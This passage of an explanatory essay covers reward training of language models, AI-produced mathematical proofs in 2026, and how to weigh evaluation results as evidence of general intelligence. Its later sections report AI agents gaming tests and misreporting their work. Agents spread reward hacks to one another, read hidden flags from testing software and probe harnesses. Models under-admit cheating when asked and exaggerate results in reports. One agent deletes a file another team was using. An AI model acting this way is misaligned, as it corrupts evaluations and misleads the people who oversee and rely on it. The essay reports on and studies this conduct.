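3. Gradient descent adjusted the network so that its first impressions came closer to what the search had found, and its estimates came closer to the actual results.

Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it wins the queen and raises the probability to 60%. Training moves the network's estimate towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better estimate. Because the search usually plays better than the network alone, the network can learn from it without human examples. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games, and four grandmasters got better at solving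 positions involving these ideas after studying examples.

Chess is a very favourable case for reinforcement learning. A program can play out any line of moves exactly, and the rules determine who has won. A program that plays itself also has an equally strong opponent, so it wins often enough to learn something even when it plays badly. A language model working on a hard mathematics problem has none of these advantages automatically.

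### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Developers can recreate some of them by choosing problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests. A verifier can then check each of the model's attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Suppose a model has two methods for one type of problem. It uses method A in 20% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right. It uses method B in the other 80% and gets 30% right. Out of 100 attempts, 42 succeed, and 18 of those, or 43%, use A. If the model learned to copy the mix of methods in its successes, it would use A 43% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three. Its success rate would rise from 42% to 82% without it being told which method was better.

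This process is weak because each attempt provides little information. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a pass or fail is a single bit, which doesn't show where a failed program went wrong, while ordinary text prediction supplies a correct answer at every token. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 98% chance of failing 16 times in 16 attempts.

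### What a base model can do in 256 tries

The toy model already knew method A, so reward training only made it use A more often. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether reward training does only this to real language models. They compared reward-trained models with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet trained on rewards. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026), reward training helped when the models had only a few tries at each problem, but with many tries the base models often did better.

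The measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in only 1% of its tries has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Here is an invented example with one easier and one harder problem:

| | Easier problem, one try | Harder problem, one try | Average, one try | Average, 256 tries |
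|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The second model is better for anyone who wants a single answer. But it can no longer solve a problem that the base model sometimes solved, because training made it rely on methods that work for the easier problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reward training they studied mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

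With many tries, some successes are luck. Answers on the AIME, an American mathematics contest often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing finds a given answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found that luck did not explain all the successes. A more basic problem is that a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough tries any base model could write any proof. The comparison is therefore meaningful only when the number of tries is practical.

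This matters most for long chains of reasoning. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it gets the whole chain right about once in a million tries, and 256 tries give it only a 0.02% chance of getting it right at least once. If training raised the success rate of each step to 95%, one try would succeed 36% of the time. Training would then make the whole solution practical to reach, even though the base model could already do each step.

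Longer training has given different results. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. In 2025 they reported that it solved some kinds of puzzle on which the base model had failed in every try. On some mathematics tests, where the base model was already strong, they found little or no gain when both models had many tries. So reward training can take a model past what its base model could realistically do, but it doesn't always. Yue's result still seems right for the shorter training he and his colleagues examined. Barzilai and colleagues also cite experiments in which models learned to combine old skills in new ways, though it is still unclear whether they can learn entirely new ones.

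### When reward can teach the steps

Gradient descent has great trouble finding a chain of reasoning when its only feedback is the loss on the final answer, as the work on parity and on tracing rings showed. Barzilai and colleagues worked out when rewards for correct final answers are enough. They assume that a network already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. Whether training favours a choice depends on this ratio:

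ratio = (chance of success with this choice) / (chance of success without it)

On average, training makes a choice more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if the ratio is below 1. For method A in the earlier example, the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the whole chain if every correct choice keeps a ratio clearly above 1 and every wrong one stays below 1. The number of updates grows roughly as the square of the chain's length, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many updates.

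Most ordinary problems probably meet this condition, because a correct step usually helps even if the model makes a mistake later. Parity doesn't, because it gives no partial credit. With 50 bits, the ratio for a correct choice exceeds 1 by less than two parts in a thousand trillion, and training time would grow exponentially with the number of bits.

The ratio also depends on how good the model is to start with. Barzilai and colleagues give a tiny example in which a model reads a 1 or a 2, each equally likely, and then writes two digits. Writing 1 and 1 always succeeds, writing 2 and 2 succeeds only if the model read a 1, and writing two different digits always fails. If the model starts out writing 1 with probability 40% at each step, a first digit of 1 leads to success 40% of the time and a first digit of 2 only 30% of the time, so training leads it to write 1 and 1 every time, which always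 succeeds. If it starts at 30%, with the same learning rule and reward, the figures are 30% and 35%, so training leads it to write 2 and 2 every time, and it stays at a 50% success rate.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about a very simple transformer with one layer. The transformer is given the links of two separate chains in a jumbled order and has to find the end of the chain that contains a marked point. The reward depends only on whether it stops at the right end. It could earn nearly full reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happened to reach the end. But if enough training examples start near the end, it provably learns to follow the links straight there, and can then follow longer chains too.

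Without easy examples, the same transformer learns almost nothing until it has trained for an exponentially long time. On a long journey, a model that still makes mistakes will probably jump between the chains several times, so it is about equally likely to finish at either end, whatever it did at any one step. The reward therefore carries almost no information about which steps were good. On a short journey, one correct step may be enough to earn the reward.

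Ran-Milo and colleagues also tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on sets of arithmetic equations in which each variable depends on others. All the test problems had difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The last model had never trained on a problem as hard as the test problems. In a simpler version of the task, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the same efficient method, working back to find which variables mattered and then calculating forwards. The model hadn't been shown these steps during reward training. But training only on very easy problems didn't work. The proof also requires the transformer to start with a slight preference for going forwards.

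These theorems show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills into longer chains than any in its training examples, as long as it has easier problems to start from. AlphaZero didn't need to be given easier problems, because playing against itself always gave it an opponent it could sometimes beat. The theorems don't settle whether reinforcement learning can create a skill that a model entirely lacks.

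### Four famous problems

Companies have published too little about their best models for outsiders to know how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from reward training. But the mathematical results of 2026 are the best available test of the claim about recombination, because nobody had written down the answers beforehand.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that, among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with far more such pairs. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites this result as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

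In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof solved a Millennium Prize problem. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that this can happen even without an outside force.

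Matrix multiplication is one of the most common operations in computing and most of what a neural network does. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps, then proved in a 111-page paper that no method can do fundamentally better. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means about a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors that could make the method useless in practice. Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, so a model that could only repeat the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove that instead.

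On 20 November, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 50,849,235 primes below a billion, which is 1,701 more than the actual 50,847,534. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is about 31,600 for a billion.

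These successes were part of a broader pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Frequent mention is a rough measure of importance, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warned in August that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is difficult to quantify. Even so, the increase is so large that a different ranking would be unlikely to reverse it.

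Counterexamples don't seem to make up a larger share of AI results than of human ones, even though a computer can search for them by trying many candidates until one works. djbinder found that they made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same proportion as djbinder did for AI, 78 out of 372 (21%), in the collection of results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

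Some of these proofs clearly reuse old ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that one of his own favourite techniques appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, and added that human mathematicians also tend to apply a few tricks again and again. In a sense every formal proof is a recombination, since each step follows one of a small number of rules. So networks may only recombine old ideas, but that places no obvious limit on what they can discover.

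### What people and proof checkers contributed

People chose the problems and sometimes had to interpret them. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a list of Erdős's open problems, which gave AI developers a set of targets. Erdős had stated some of the problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each.

After that, the amount of human help varied enormously. In August, OpenAI solved ten major problems with an early version of Astra, using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up as papers, and it then translated them into a form a computer could check. Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of about three hours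 of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which rules out teams of thousands of agents.

The October collection also shows how often the method fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 results, or roughly 9%. About two-thirds of these solved the whole problem, and most of the others solved special cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on that scale as normal in advanced mathematics.

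Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that he set the direction by proposing to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and then found the right place to apply them. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there. He singles out Claude's suggestion for adapting an argument about a related, easier problem. One ingredient of that argument has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Claude proposed replacing it with a long chain of transformations, whose length would be the square root of the number of terms in the sum.

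No person could have checked the result by reading it. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to over 250,000 pages. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified the proof in about a day. They confirmed four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.
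- The code compiles. Dozens of people tried it and got the same output.
- The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages agreed, and two of these come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

Only the first of these requires human judgement, and it can be a weak point for less famous problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the October results, 42% had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

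### Would the method work outside mathematics?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that we can learn much from it about general intelligence. He argues that a brilliant mathematician guided the work, and that current AI could not have done it alone. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing similar. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force in a special-purpose system that did not generalise to much else.

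He is right that Alpöge mattered, but most of the year's results had much less guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta contrasted Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The comparison with Deep Blue also seems weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also translate software and learn unfamiliar games.

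Marcus's point about Lean is partly right. Models don't always need a proof checker to find a proof. In August the model formalised its arguments after finding them, and more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. But nobody would have believed a 250,000-page argument if Lean hadn't checked it. Checkable answers probably also mattered during training, because mathematics and code offer an almost unlimited supply of problems with reliable rewards. Whether relying on Lean also supports Marcus's case for built-in symbols is a separate question.

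Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the methods should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He and Marcus seem to agree roughly on which tasks the methods can handle, but they disagree about how much important work those tasks include.

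### Theorems without understanding

The mathematician David Bessis has a different objection that applies even if every proof is correct. He argues that the purpose of mathematics is to improve human understanding, and that theorems are more like evidence that somebody has understood something. On this view, 17 million lines of proof that nobody can follow have settled a question but haven't yet given mathematicians the understanding they wanted.

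This account explains well why many mathematicians felt more lost than delighted. It is less persuasive as a claim about what AI can do, because people have learned from some of these proofs. Shpilka (2026) explained OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices within weeks of its appearance, and wrote out an explicit version, in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

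But Toby Ord has cautioned that there is very little evidence yet of AI asking powerful questions, and this still applies because people had posed nearly all of the famous problems long before.

### Inventing a training method

Research on AI itself is a good test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because anyone can measure whether a new training method works. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, addresses the weakness of a single pass-or-fail result. It lets a model learn from its mistakes by using feedback, such as an error message, to identify which parts of an attempt to change.

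The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still improved less than the human method, even though their training data included information about it.

One likely reason is that testing an idea was possible but slow. Lean can reject a faulty step almost immediately, while a new training method needs a whole training run, and a small gain may be due to chance. Zhao argues that the quality of feedback limits what machines can learn more than model size or the choice of algorithm does. He ranks tasks from those with no useful feedback, through those with noisy and indirect feedback, to formal proofs, where a program can verify every answer. This ranking is only a proposal, but it fits the contrast between the two kinds of research better than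 a simple division into checkable and uncheckable work. If it is right, cheaper and faster experiments should help models a good deal.

Epoch's test covered only one invention, and the two models that had never seen the human method were already behind the best models by the time of the Riemann proof. But Epoch's later test of everyday research found similar weaknesses in stronger models. Hong reports that they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. In the October test, the models' written reports also exaggerated what they had achieved, and people had to read the reports to notice this.

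## What success on many tasks would show

The same families of AI models prove famous theorems, learn unfamiliar games and exaggerate their results in research reports. One explanation is that they have a general ability to reason, which sometimes fails. Another is that developers have trained so many narrow abilities into them that at least one applies to almost every task they are given. Both explanations predict many successes, so we can't tell which is right by counting successes.

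### Two explanations of the same record

What matters is how much more likely a result is under one explanation than under the other. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Task the system passes | Chance if its ability is general | Chance if it has many narrow abilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 |
| New kind | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |

Suppose someone starts by thinking the two explanations are equally likely. If the system passes a familiar kind of task, the chance that its ability is general rises from 50% to 51%. If it passes a new kind, the chance rises to 89%. If it fails the new kind, the chance falls to 18%, because a system with only narrow abilities fails such tasks nine times in ten and a general reasoner fails them twice in ten.

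Passing many familiar tasks is also weak evidence of generality. Passing 90 out of 100 independent familiar tasks favours generality over narrow abilities by only a factor of three, while passing 85 favours narrow abilities by slightly more than three. A difference of five passes therefore reverses the conclusion, and the assumed probabilities of passing could easily be wrong by five percentage points.

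In practice, outsiders have to guess which tasks are new to a model, because leading companies seldom publish their training data. If a system with narrow abilities had practised something similar to the new task, it might pass with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the ratio would fall from 8 to 2.

### A hundred similar tasks

If a test contains 100 puzzles that all depend on the same unfamiliar trick, a system that knows the trick solves all of them and a system that doesn't solves none. With the same invented numbers, a general reasoner has an 80% chance of working out the trick, and a system with narrow abilities has a 10% chance of happening to know it. A perfect score therefore favours generality by a factor of 8, the same as one solved puzzle. Treating the puzzles as independent would wrongly give a factor of 8^100. Solving just three puzzles with unrelated tricks would be stronger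 evidence, favouring generality by a factor of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512.

Real tests fall in between, but the number of attempts often makes them look larger than they are. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) tests models on private software from real companies. It has 640 scored attempts but only ten tasks. Repeating a task helps measure a model's reliability, but gives little evidence of how wide a range of tasks it can do.

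Agents that work together are even less independent, because they copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A thousand successes from such a team could all come from one agent's discovery, whether it was a good idea or a way to fool the test.

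### Could it all be memory?

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme case of a system with narrow abilities. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Their machine finds one that begins with everything the two speakers have typed so far and prints its next line. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. But because the machine only looks up replies, any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers.

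Block concludes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even if only one is intelligent. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls this the best argument against judging a machine by its behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the use of language by the machine in Block's argument, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence.

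No one could build Block's machine. If a conversation is 600 words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10⁶⁰⁰ conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because his point was about what intelligence is. But anyone testing a real system knows roughly how big it is. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that a long enough conversation can therefore rule out memorisation for all practical purposes.

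A similar argument applies to language models. Suppose there are 1,000 basic skills, such as using a metaphor or converting units. They form about half a million pairs, 166 million groups of three, and 8.25 trillion groups of five. The main training run of the largest K2 model used 15.1 trillion tokens, or 151 billion passages of 100 tokens. Even if every passage used a different group of five skills, the training text would cover less than 2% of those groups.

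*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues that a model becomes competent at combinations of skills about as naturally as at single skills, without seeing most of the combinations in training. This assumes that ordinary text mixes skills at random and that a falling loss means the model is getting better at the skills behind the text.

Dingli Yu and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned this into a test called Skill-Mix in 2023. They gave a model a random topic and a random set of language skills, and asked for a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and the researchers argued that many of these combinations could not have been in its training text. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reported that smaller models trained on texts with two or three skills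 got better at combining four or five.

These results are good evidence that the models don't rely on memory alone, but weaker evidence that they can reason generally. Arora and Goyal guarantee competence only on text like the training text, and they accept that a model may fail to learn many skills or sometimes misapply them. A system could also recombine many familiar skills and still be unable to learn a new one.

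### Leaks, coaching and cheating

Success is also weaker evidence of general reasoning if the system could have passed in some other way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the answer to a new kind of task had leaked into the training data, and that any system would pass if it had. The chance of passing becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 for a general reasoner and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 for a system with narrow abilities. Even a 20% chance of a leak therefore lowers the ratio of these chances from 8 to 3.

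Keeping the questions private makes leaks less likely. On Specific Labs' private software, whose solutions aren't on the public internet, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of attempts, the best result in the comparison. But, as with the hidden ARC games, privacy doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares such training to coaching a student for a standard school exam. The student learns something, but the score overstates how well the student would do elsewhere.

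Outsiders often can't tell whether a test is sound. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Cheating can substantially inflate scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each task required a model to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when Kouremetis excluded passes that involved cheating. Models had looked up published solutions or read the flag from the testing software. Strict warnings reduced the share of attempts with cheating from 33% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the testing software, which is harder to block.

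The rates vary widely between models. On 1 December, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

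| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

We can't subtract these rates from a model's scores on other tests, because the opportunities to cheat differ. But they do give us reason to be much more suspicious of an unaudited pass by Gemini 3.8 Flash than of one by GPT-6.2 Astra. Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Britain's AI Security Institute used another language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. All five leading models cheated, and when asked about it afterwards they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute warns that its cheating figures are lower bounds, because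 the monitoring model may miss cases.

A model that cheats on a test may still be capable. If it finds the flag in the test's own files, it has solved a different problem from the one the testers wanted to measure. The result is poor evidence that the model can break into a well-defended system, but it may be quite good evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar one.

### What a failure can mean

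Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A model may fail because the test is poor, as with Apple's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. It may also lack practice that ordinary training could supply, or it may have reached a limit that such training can't overcome.

Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. If repairing the test removes the failure, the failure was weak evidence about the model. If training on similar tasks removes it, gradient descent can evidently learn the skill, though the need for that training is some evidence that the model's ability was narrow. Only a proof, or a failure that persists through large increases in relevant data and computing, points towards a limit in principle.

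An investigator can easily confuse these explanations, as Epoch AI's trial of models on its own work shows. Hong and colleagues gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. When GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

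The two best models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but a manager would have rejected or revised their work on every task. These results are compatible. If a task has ten separate criteria and a model meets each with probability 0.65, it meets all ten only about once in 75 attempts. At 0.95, it would meet all ten 60% of the time. An improvement from 65% to 95% could therefore look like a sudden jump from useless to useful.

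No model met the standard on any task, but the choice of tasks also affects this result. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks that models pass makes sense for tracking what they still can't do, but it makes them look less capable than they are.

Hong reports that in November even the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores fell short of the employee standard. The benchmarks evidently miss something that matters in this kind of work. The trial covered only eleven tasks at one research organisation, and most of the failures look like poor judgement that training might improve. It is therefore better evidence about whether neural networks can reason generally now than about whether they ever will.

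### Occupations, robots and forecasts

How broad a model appears depends partly on who chooses the fields it is tested in. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) test models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They criticise rival tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They leave out industries such as government and real estate because they expect the best models to matter less there. That is reasonable for an investor but a poor way to measure generality, because developers have most reason to train AI in the fields where it is most valuable.

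An overall score can also hide uneven abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall on Epoch's index, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are modest, and larger gaps appear when models attempt work that isn't done on a screen.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

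A language model that can operate a humanoid robot after five practice attempts is impressive evidence of breadth, and much more surprising than another good exam result. But Astra's 61 successes were very unevenly spread across the tasks. It succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, and every model walked to its goal in every attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes. It succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other tasks. Across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

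Either explanation can account for this. A general reasoner might lack practice at handling cloth, while a system with narrow abilities would succeed where its skills happened to apply. Testing people on the laundry task with the same simulated hands would help. If they failed too, we would learn very little about reasoning from the task.

Another, more worrying robot experiment shows that success on a written version of a task can be a poor guide to the task itself. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the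 situations to expose failures, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use.

The same researchers also cite work in which GPT-6 Astra handled objects better than leading models built for robots. This would be strong evidence for generality if Astra had little training on robots, because a system with only narrow abilities should lose to a specialist. But outsiders don't know how much of that training Astra had.

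Forecasting contests have a different advantage, since their answers can't leak before they exist. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before. In a separate Metaculus comparison covering May to August, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson of Metaculus described in December as a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

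The questions in forecasting contests cover politics, economics, science and other subjects, so a forecaster needs wide knowledge. But the task is always to estimate a probability from available evidence, and models can practice on many past questions whose outcomes are known. Success in these contests is therefore strong evidence that models can apply one kind of reasoning to many subjects, but weaker evidence that they can learn a new kind.

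### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Four researchers, three of them at the University of California San Diego, argued in February that AI already has human-level intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) claim that the case is straightforward once we clear up some confusions and hold machines to the standards we apply to people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence".

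They don't rely on one decisive test. In an account for the university, Johnson describes three levels of increasingly demanding evidence:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

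Chen and colleagues think that leading models had already met the first two, and that the third can't be necessary because few people meet it. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require many features of human thinking. This seems right about having a working body. A person who can't move can still reason about anything, so a model's trouble with physical tasks like laundry doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence.

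Their comparison with people is less convincing. We can infer that a student is generally intelligent from good results in a few subjects because we know the student has not had time to practise every kind of exam question. A model trained on trillions of tokens could have practised nearly everything its examiners thought to ask, so the same results are weaker evidence of general intelligence. Olympiad problems and PhD-level exam questions are also popular targets for training.

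A month later, even the best model scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which was direct evidence against the claim. If general intelligence means being a general reasoner, the announcement was probably premature.

Chen and colleagues' position would be easier to defend now, because models have since mastered those games and produced mathematical results that arguably reach the superhuman level. The remaining objections are mostly about uneven ability and unreliable work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Chen and colleagues could fairly answer that people are jagged too, since few mathematicians could also design a chip. But most capable people can tell when an experiment failed because they set it up badly, and Epoch's trial suggests that leading models can't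 yet do this reliably.

### Which results would change people's minds?

A result should count most against a view if it was very unlikely under that view and likely under a rival one. Another benchmark record in mathematics or programming would now be weak evidence, because everyone expects one.

Amodei and others who trust gradient training expect broader training to improve performance on tasks outside the training data. They would have most reason to reconsider if testers invented several unrelated kinds of task and successive models stayed near zero on all of them while improving on familiar tasks. The case against their view would be stronger still if a different learning method succeeded on the new tasks with the same data.

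Marcus's view that designers must build in variables and rules would be hardest to maintain if a model without a code interpreter or any other tool could learn a new rule from a few examples and apply it reliably to cases of any kind or length that fit in its context. His view would gain support if removing such tools ruined a strong model's performance on new problems and if, with the tools, a much weaker model did nearly as well as the strong one.

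LeCun, Sutton and Chollet all doubt current training methods, but different results would count against each of their views. LeCun should be surprised if a model trained almost entirely on text could handle laundry and dishes in unfamiliar homes as well as one trained on video and physical experience. Sutton should be surprised if a system with fixed weights spent a year in a demanding job and, using only its notes, improved as much as a good new employee. Chollet's measure accounts for everything a learner has already practised, so he would need to see a model whose developers had published all its training data. If people searched that data and found nothing resembling a new kind of task, and the model then learned the task from three examples, he would have little reason to attribute its success to practice.
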